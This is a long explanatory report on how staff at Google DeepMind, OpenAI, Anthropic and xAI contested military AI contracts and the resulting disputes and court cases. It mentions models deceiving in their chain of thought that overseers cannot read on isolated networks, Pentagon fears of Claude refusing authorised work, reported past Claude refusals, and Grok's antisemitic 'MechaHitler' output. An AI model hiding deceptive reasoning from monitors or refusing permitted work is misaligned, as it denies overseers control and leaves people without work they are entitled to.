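It is less clear who can overrule the reviewers. Turner writes that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, signed the classified agreement two months later, and employees on every side of the argument treated the decision as his. No public evidence shows whether the reviewers approved that agreement, objected to it, or even saw it.

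### The end of the pledge

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised that the military would not use the lab's technology. DeepMind and its founders also signed a public pledge against autonomous weapons in 2018. By 2024, Google's Cloud business was selling AI developed inside DeepMind to several governments and militaries. TIME reported that nearly 200 of the lab's workers signed a letter that year asking Google to drop its military contracts, which they said broke the company's own rules.

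On 4 February 2025 Google removed the prohibitions on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, co-wrote the announcement. He said in a later interview that the world had become much more dangerous, that people could no longer assume democratic values would win out, and that Google needed to work with governments. He added that the principles still included international law and human rights.

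Hassabis also said that "nothing's changed about our principles", because the basic test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. Turner replies that this is inconsistent with deleting two explicit prohibitions. He seems right, because a company that weighs benefits against harms may decide to supply a weapon, which a ban on weapons would rule out.

A better defence of the change comes from Hassabis's comments on DeepMind's earlier attempt to write itself a safety charter. According to *The Infinity Machine*, a book about him, he said that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. Google's 2018 line might have allowed Maven, so it was arguably in the wrong place. But Google could have redrawn the line instead of removing it, and named the uses that still worried it.

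### What the classified agreement reportedly allows

In late April 2026, The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon could now use Google's Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and Anthropic had refused.

Google acknowledges making an agreement. Its public-sector unit called it an amendment to an existing contract, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement's wording is less well established. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* notes that the reported phrase came from a single anonymous source and that Google has never confirmed the specific terms. However, a source separately confirmed "all lawful use" to Axios, according to its article *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

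The parties reportedly agreed that nobody "should" use the system for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons, including target selection, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Contract lawyers generally treat "should" as weaker than "shall", and Turner considers the clause non-binding. The reported text does not define "appropriate". The oversight condition may apply to both uses, so the clause could permit mass surveillance as long as a person oversees it. The clause adds little on weapons because Pentagon policy already requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

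Google also reportedly has no right to control or veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust the model's safety settings and filters when the government asks. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, reads this to mean that Google would have to remove any safeguard in the model that prevented a lawful use. Legal experts also told Nolan that US authorities may lawfully buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which can amount to mass surveillance of Americans. If they are right, a restriction to lawful purposes doesn't prevent such surveillance, one of the two things staff feared most.

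Google's defence is that it applies its expertise to areas such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. In the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, a spokesperson said that access to its commercial models through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model) was "a responsible approach to supporting national security".

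With an ordinary API, the provider can scan requests for misuse. Turner guesses that the military instead runs Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back to Google. It seems unlikely that commanders would send classified plans to a company's engineers. If he is right, Google can't see or stop forbidden uses.

Turner also warns about the model itself. Safety researchers look for signs of deception in a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's overseers can't read this reasoning on an isolated network, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to do so. An engineer could rate and reduce this technical hazard, but better contract language on surveillance would not address it.

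Google has a reasonable point about control. Armed forces would hardly let a supplier veto operations during a war, and even Turner doesn't want Google's engineers to read military traffic. He proposed that a neutral auditor acceptable to both sides check compliance.

### Warnings before the deal

Managers had at least two months' notice of the objections. In late February, after reports that Google was close to a deal, about 250 employees signed a petition Turner had organised. They asked Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to do everything he could to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Dean had signed the 2018 pledge against autonomous weapons, and in March he publicly backed Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. It isn't known whether he pressed Pichai on Google's own negotiations.

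Turner says senior managers repeatedly assured him that Google would not sign an "all lawful use" agreement. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, citing the company's government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. On 1 April he sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal, written on his vacation days. It allowed missile defence and logistics but required human control over each attack. It also called for a review body of seven senior staff under the chief scientist. Executives could overrule this body, but a yearly report to all AI employees would disclose each time they did.

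The last provision resembles risk acceptance in the military's procedure. Managers could still go ahead, but they would have to leave a record that others could read.

According to Turner, Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. They passed him to their own staff, who told him to expect no answer for months, and he never received an assessment. He acknowledges there may have been a legitimate complication he didn't know about, and he doesn't allege that anyone punished him. But by his account, Google never gave him a reasoned rejection, so he never learned whether anyone with authority had considered the warning.

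Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported that organisers released a letter on 27 April urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. More than 600 people signed it, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. News of the agreement broke almost immediately afterwards. Turner says he learned of the agreement late at night from a chat group, and that Google never announced it internally.

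A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the letter had gathered about 1,000 signatures by early May and that many colleagues still hadn't heard of the deal. Management responded mainly by telling staff in a memo that Google "proudly" works with the US military.

### The union campaign in London

In May, Communication Workers Union members at DeepMind in Britain voted 98 percent in favour of seeking union recognition, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. The union and another, Unite, wanted to represent at least 1,000 staff. They demanded that Google stop supplying AI to the Israeli and US militaries, restore the old pledge, create an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds.

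Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise", according to Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*. Both statements can be true, because only existing union members had voted. The 98 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what the rest of the office thinks.

DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*, which draws on The Guardian. The talks did not settle the matter, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the state body that handles such disputes, to confirm they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. A union official said management had treated the talks as "box-ticking". DeepMind said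 it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

At the start of December, staff expected to vote soon, and about 1,200 of them would be covered, according to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the union. Even a clear victory might not give them a say over military contracts. Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026) notes that British law limits unions' influence to matters such as working conditions. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind now says they may negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts they work on.

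### Two researchers who left for different reasons

When Turner published his essay in July, the only other person he knew to have left over the deal was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android phone software. More people followed. In October the BBC spoke to several workers who had resigned from DeepMind or were about to, and named Sofia Liguori and Andreas Kirsch. Kahawatungu's *Google staff resign in backlash over its AI contracts with military* reprints most of the BBC article. Google would have to do different things to satisfy each of the workers, though news reports tend to present them as making one complaint.

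Liguori, a research engineer in London, had spent three years applying AI to electricity grids. She told the BBC that Google's growing work with the US and Israeli militaries made her ashamed to work there, and that she didn't agree with "this direction". In a letter to the company, quoted in *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts* (Paul, 2026), she wrote that its technology "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war". A more accurate model or a better audit would not address that objection.

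She objected not only to military work but also to what she called the unregulated integration of AI "without red lines", according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, so firm limits might have met part of her complaint. She accuses Google of complicity in genocide in Gaza. Israel strongly rejects the charge of genocide, and Google rejects the premise that its technology is being used to harm civilians.

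Kirsch, an AI researcher, told the BBC that Google's governance and oversight were "not sufficient or meaningful enough" for military and classified settings. He said the company seemed to have no veto over how the Pentagon used its AI and little visibility into what happened to it after delivery. He has also argued that current models are "not robust enough" for such uses, according to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*.

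Google could address Kirsch's concerns without giving up defence work by negotiating a right to audit and publishing test results for the tasks the Pentagon has in mind. Tests could also disprove his claim about robustness. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once directed Maven, gave Kirsch some support, telling the BBC that the Pentagon's philosophy seemed to be to deploy as fast and as widely as possible, potentially at the expense of rigorous testing.

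The usual reply to Liguori and Kirsch is that rivals won't wait. Cameron Chell, whose company Draganfly supplies drones to armed forces, told Dennis for Military.com that holding back would be "absolutely irresponsible" because adversaries are moving as fast as they can. This is a serious answer to Liguori but a weaker one to Kirsch, because an army gains nothing from quickly deploying a model that misidentifies its targets.

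### Google's channels for concerns

Google's reply to the BBC described its contract review and said the company had "dedicated channels for employees to safely raise any concerns" and strict policies against retaliation. The reply did not address the veto or what Google can see on a classified network.

The channels clearly exist in some form. Turner wrote to three chief executives, argued his case on an internal discussion board and received an instruction from one of the three, but he did not get a decision. A channel that lets staff raise concerns without requiring anyone to answer them can prevent retaliation and still leave a warning unresolved.

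Staff who get no answer inside the company also risk breaking their contracts if they speak publicly. Kirsch wrote that colleagues were scared to talk about AI safety and warfare because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Liguori spoke to the BBC despite such a restriction, and then released the agreement. Steinhorn reports that it bars DeepMind's researchers for life from disparaging the company, and that the company is now looking to amend the clause, including in existing contracts. Such a change would be a result of the October resignations, but it would not affect what the Pentagon may do.

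A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin has brought a legal claim alleging that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes his account, and no ruling has been reported.

### Why protest worked in 2018 and not in 2026

The simplest difference is size. Staff opposition drew more than 4,000 signatures in 2018 and about 1,000 in 2026. But that doesn't explain why fewer people signed in 2026, or show that 4,000 signatures would have been enough that year.

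Laura Nolan, who left Google over Maven, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting have left tech workers with less influence. This explanation is plausible for Google as a whole, but it fits DeepMind badly. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the lab was struggling to keep its top researchers, and Steinhorn writes that it has had no layoffs in years. Turner had reasoned that ten people whom Google couldn't replace would matter more than a hundred engineers. He never assembled ten who would threaten to leave together, so nobody knows whether the threat would have worked.

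Competition explains less than it seems to. Google could point out in 2026 that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, but it had withdrawn earlier even though Microsoft and Amazon were already working for the Pentagon in 2018. Researchers complained about the two companies' Pentagon work in an open letter quoted by Fortune (2018).

By 2026, the political consequences of refusing military work had become much more severe. Google lost a contract when it dropped Maven, but when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, the government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told defence contractors to stop using its products. Google signed about two months later, when it had a large government business to protect and antitrust cases pending. The timing is consistent with fear of a similar penalty, but that fear can't explain why Google had dropped its weapons pledge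 a year before the government penalised Anthropic. Hassabis's stated reason, that the world had become more dangerous, would explain both decisions. Google's leaders may have come to believe in defence work, but the public record doesn't show whether they acted from that belief or from fear of the administration.

Google had also made protest harder. It dismissed 28 employees in 2024 after protests against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with Israel, according to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026). Laura Nolan says that Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven. Turner understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he wrote privately to people who had reacted to his post with a heart. All of this helps to explain why fewer people signed, but not why management went ahead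 despite the objections of 600 people, some of them vice presidents.

The 2018 protest may have hurt the later one. In March 2026, some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn from Maven, according to a New York Times report that Turner quotes. They worried that it could withdraw again. Any sign that Pichai was yielding to his staff would have confirmed their doubts while Google was negotiating for the contract.

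## OpenAI's and Anthropic's disputes over military contract terms

OpenAI banned "military and warfare" uses of its technology until January 2024. By December 2024 it had agreed to help Anduril improve its defences against drones, and some employees objected within hours. A larger dispute followed in early 2026, when the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, told the company to drop two limits on how the armed forces could use its models. Anthropic refused, and the government penalised it on 27 February, the same day that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

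### OpenAI's partnership with Anduril

Anduril announced its partnership with OpenAI on 4 December 2024. It said the work would help the military "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats" (The Washington Times, 2024). OpenAI's models would be trained on Anduril's database of drone threats.

OpenAI employees objected on an internal forum the same day. The Washington Post saw the messages, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Partners with Anduril, Leaving Some Employees Concerned Over Militarization of AI* quotes its report. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to stopping drones, and asked how it would prevent its use against aircraft with people aboard. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Another worried about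 OpenAI's reputation, and some supported the deal.

Executives replied that the work was purely defensive. They also argued that elected governments need the best technology, because authoritarian states will pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States arms authoritarian allies too.

The employees' concern about the line between defence and offence was reasonable, because software that spots an aircraft, assesses whether it is dangerous and helps someone choose a response does much the same job whether the aircraft is a cheap drone or a piloted jet. A model trained on drones wouldn't automatically recognise jets, but a weapons company could retrain it, and Anduril also builds drones for lethal attacks. It isn't public whether the contract ruled this out. Anduril (2024) promised "robust oversight" and "technically-informed protocols", phrases that don't specify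 who would provide the oversight.

The Decoder reports no punishment of the critics and no change to the deal. The critics had learned of the deal from the announcement, so they could comment only after executives had made the decision.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

The best account of the 2026 dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that, with noted exceptions, neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Claude Gov's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

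At first the Pentagon didn't treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi calls the Pentagon's demand highly unusual contract language.

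Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On weapons, he argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for the job and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law was not written to address the surveillance AI makes possible, and warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

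Amodei's claim about reliability is the kind of warning a safety officer gives about a product, but he gave it to the customer as the company's chief executive. An engineer could test that claim, whereas his argument about surveillance law is a political one that no test would settle. The court case did not depend on whether he was right about either.

### From ultimatum to blacklist

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the department had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy into military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the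 limits. Lin observed that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic answered that it would not change its position and would sue, and that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban.

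The formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March and was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the letter affected only customers who used Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed him about a new draft of the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Two days earlier, Michael had signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin found the email and the memo hard to reconcile.

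### Who should decide how a lawful tool is used

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the law govern what the armed forces do, and that a supplier such as Anthropic, whose chief executive Amodei was not elected, shouldn't add its own rules. Commanders also have to know beforehand that a tool will work, and can't plan to use one whose maker may object during an operation.

As an example, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If exceptions worked that way, they would be useless during a missile attack. Lin read the remark as an offer of flexibility, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Both readings are fair, because allowing exceptions is less strict than a flat ban, but only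 Anthropic could have granted them.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability, the operation's legality or something else. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael identified nothing the company had done to stop the use. Part of safety staff's job is to ask how customers use a risky product, and suppliers have a reason to stop asking if the government treats the question itself as a sign of disloyalty.

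In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, Anthropic's limits would have barely restricted the military. But the Pentagon could reply that Anthropic gains nothing by banning what is already illegal, unless it wants a say in what the law forbids. The disagreement is over cases where the law is unclear or permissive, such as buying Americans' personal data from brokers.

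The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to buy from another vendor, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch, and Lin agreed that the department could choose any vendor it liked. Michael defended the restriction on other companies on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his argument that the department's suppliers are weapons developers, so a model they can't use to develop weapons is a risk to the supply chain.

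He cited bans on weapons development and "battlefield management", but neither is one of the two limits in the court record. He may have meant Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms, which are stricter than its terms for the Pentagon. If so, giving contractors the military terms might have solved the problem.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two different laws. It won in California and lost in Washington.

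| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Court | Judge Lin, federal district court | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
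| What the law covers, as the court read it | Sabotage or subversion by an adversary | Manipulation of the product, whatever the motive |

Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. But the evidence before Lin showed that once a Claude model is on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down, or see what anyone asks it. The government dropped its claim of a "backdoor" and argued mainly that it couldn't trust Anthropic, citing the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law.

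Her finding is about a government punishing a supplier and does not cover employers who punish employees, but it still matters to safety staff. A company that expects such punishment has less reason to pass their warnings on to a military customer.

The D.C. Circuit's April order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), said Anthropic's refusal of the terms had prompted the designation, whereas Lin later attributed it mainly to the company's public criticism. The judges weighed what they called the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

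In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. But Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and the judges thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make Claude refuse work the department considered authorised. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

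The two rulings conflict less on the facts than it seems, because Lin focused mostly on a model already in the Pentagon's hands, which Anthropic cannot alter, while the appeals court also considered the next model, which Anthropic could train differently. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the appeals court also cited past refusals by Claude, though Anthropic had since resolved them. One such refusal raised before Lin involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the commercial version of Claude.

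The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model before approving it. The tests should catch a model that often refuses orders, but they might miss one that refuses only in rare circumstances. The majority's fear therefore has some basis, though it would apply to any AI supplier that trains its own models.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no question important enough for the full court, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case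 Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition has been reported.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may still use it. The government has been inconsistent. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April.

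### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees at a meeting on the afternoon of Friday 27 February that a potential agreement with the Pentagon was emerging. He announced the deal on X a few hours later, according to Goldman (2026), a Fortune reporter. OpenAI had started preparing before its staff knew about the deal. Its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and had been working on them since.

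The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", essentially the demand Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless announced three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores. It claimed its contract gave better protection than Anthropic's had, because OpenAI would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that The Information published.

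OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, also filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

Current and former OpenAI employees criticised the agreement on social media, and many people uninstalled ChatGPT that weekend, Palazzolo reports. On the night of Monday 2 March, OpenAI announced an amendment. The original text had barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, which could suggest that some monitoring was allowed. The new text bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons" and covers personal data bought from companies. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

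This was an improvement, and it closed the gap over purchased data that legal experts later saw in Google's reported terms. But the word "intentionally" excludes a danger Amodei had described, that a model could gather more information about Americans than anyone intended.

OpenAI presented the amendment as clarifying its principles. Its original post had already claimed that the contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance, so the need for new wording three days after the deal suggests the first version was rushed. OpenAI made the change after employees and customers complained publicly, and it isn't clear whether internal complaints alone would have been enough to prompt it.

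### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

Caitlin Kalinowski, a hardware executive at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement in early March. She wrote that "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got", according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026) on 8 March.

In that statement, she objected to how the decision was made. She didn't condemn military work as such or say that OpenAI should have refused the contract, and she said that she had "deep respect" for Altman and the team. But she also named two uses that she evidently thought needed firm limits, so a longer discussion with the same result might not have kept her at the company.

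OpenAI replied that the agreement made clear its red lines of "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", but Kalinowski's complaint was about the deliberation behind the contract rather than its contents. The dates support her complaint, since the staff meeting took place hours before the announcement and the surveillance terms changed within three days. Executives and lawyers may have debated the terms for weeks beforehand, but OpenAI hasn't published any record of it. It isn't clear whether Kalinowski had warned anyone in the company before the deal, so her resignation is better evidence that she disagreed with the company than that it suppressed a warning.

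### One clause on a classified network

The value of a written limit depends on who interprets it, who can see a breach and what the supplier can do about one. Under the weapons clause that OpenAI published, for example, the system "will not be used to independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

The contract clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line because it applies only where law or policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes the policy, and its existing rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. The word "independently" in the clause leaves more. If the model picks ten targets and an officer approves the list in a minute, the Pentagon could reasonably say that the officer directed the attack, while an OpenAI researcher could reasonably say that the model did.

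OpenAI says the Pentagon can't loosen the limit by rewriting its policy, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 25 January 2023, but only in a sentence about testing. The words "Department policy" in the limit itself have no date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

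Detecting a breach is even harder. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. A monitoring program gave each request to Claude Gov a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read the scores. OpenAI says it can check for breaches itself because it runs the models in the cloud with classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests.

If OpenAI's monitoring works as described, the company can see much more than Anthropic could. But a classifier examines only the request and the answer, so it can't detect how people use the answer. A request to find vehicles in an image looks the same whether the result goes to an analyst or a weapon. OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers may know the context, but they can't share classified details with colleagues who lack clearance. The executives who would have to confront the Pentagon might therefore need clearance themselves,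 or have to take the researchers' word.

OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need to run the model on the weapon itself, which the agreement doesn't allow. A drone that must keep fighting after an enemy jams its radio link would need this, but a weapon with a working link could take its instructions from a model in the cloud.

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if it found a breach. Doing so over one disputed strike would be drastic, because the armed forces would also lose the model for harmless work such as translation. It could also hurt OpenAI. When Anthropic refused new terms, Hegseth told it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful.

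OpenAI could take the milder step of blocking the forbidden request, and it says it has full discretion over its safeguards. It is in a better position than Anthropic because the Pentagon has agreed to those safeguards in advance. But the D.C. Circuit has accepted that a supplier can be blacklisted over fears that its model might refuse authorised work, and it gave great weight to the Pentagon's own view of what a contract authorises. If OpenAI reads "independently" more strictly than the Pentagon does, each request it blocks could count against it, unless the full court rehears Anthropic's case and decides otherwise.

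## An xAI engineer's lawsuit and the Pentagon's adoption of Grok

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023 as what he called a safer alternative to OpenAI. It now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. In June 2026 Devin Kim, an engineer who had worked on Grok, sued both companies, alleging that xAI had fired him for warning about the chatbot's safety. Press accounts of the lawsuit don't mention military use, but the US armed forces were adopting Grok during the same period, and officials in several agencies had doubts about it.

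### Kim's work and his complaints

Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of the first members of its post-training team, which adjusts how a model behaves after it has learned from large amounts of text. He later led research tooling, building systems that sped up Grok's development. Before joining xAI, he led a project at the data company Scale AI that taught AI systems to detect harmful content, according to *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. Safety doesn't seem to have been his main assignment at xAI.

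Kim says he repeatedly complained to his supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) quotes his lawyers as writing that he warned this "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", ranging from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. The word "unlawful" matters to his case because California's main whistleblower statute protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking.

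In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed "deprecated code" and manipulation by users, according to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*. Kim says he then worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias, and his lawyers argue that the episode proved him right. It showed that Grok could fail in roughly the way he says he feared. But the press accounts don't date any of his earlier complaints, so it's unclear whether he predicted the failure beforehand.

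### Jimmy Ba and the presentation that Kim never gave

Kim blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports his lawyers' claim that Ba ignored Musk's instructions to the company to obey the law and put safety processes in place. Kim also alleges that Ba once told him "AI will kill us all anyway". Ba could have meant that safeguards were pointless or been making a grim joke.

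Kim also alleges that around August 2025 Ba misrepresented aspects of Grok Code 1, a model for programmers, to avoid safety testing required by EU law, and indicated that he would rather release an unsafe model than one that performed badly. Musk "ultimately had to intervene", according to the complaint. Press accounts don't specify what Musk did or whether the testing then took place. This claim should be easier to check than a remark in conversation, because xAI would have records of what it told European regulators, and Musk could confirm or deny his own part.

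Kim planned to present his safety findings to the company's leaders in the week of 15 September 2025. He alleges that Ba called him to a meeting first and told him they should "go [their] separate ways", without giving a satisfactory reason. If so, Ba prevented Kim from presenting the findings to the leaders himself. The timing suggests that the planned presentation may have prompted Ba's decision, but messages showing when he made it and what he knew about the presentation would be much stronger evidence.

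Kim announced his departure on X on 3 October. The opening lines, reproduced in LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sued by Former Engineer Over Grok Safety Whistleblowing Claims*, are cheerful and praise the systems his team had built. The post is weak evidence of why he left, since people often write politely about a job they have just lost, but xAI could cite those lines as a sign that he left on good terms.

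### The companies' reply and the state of the case

Kim filed the lawsuit in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to list its shares. The case number is 26CV495445, according to a law firm's blog post, *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*. Kim accuses xAI and SpaceX of retaliation and wrongful discharge, and wants damages and a declaration that they acted unlawfully. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with AI's risks, had named him its president. His new job and the share listing drew attention to the case.

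Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment. TechCrunch also asked Ba, who had left xAI in February 2026, but no reply has been reported. By December 2026, no ruling, settlement or detailed answer from the companies had been publicly reported. Kim's claims about his treatment therefore remain allegations, and xAI hasn't even publicly confirmed that it dismissed him.

### Its limited bearing on military use

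Kim's warning about weapons concerned the dangerous information Grok might spread, not how an army might use the chatbot. He isn't reported to have objected to any military contract, although the Pentagon awarded one to xAI while he still worked there. A court could decide every claim in his favour without considering the armed forces.

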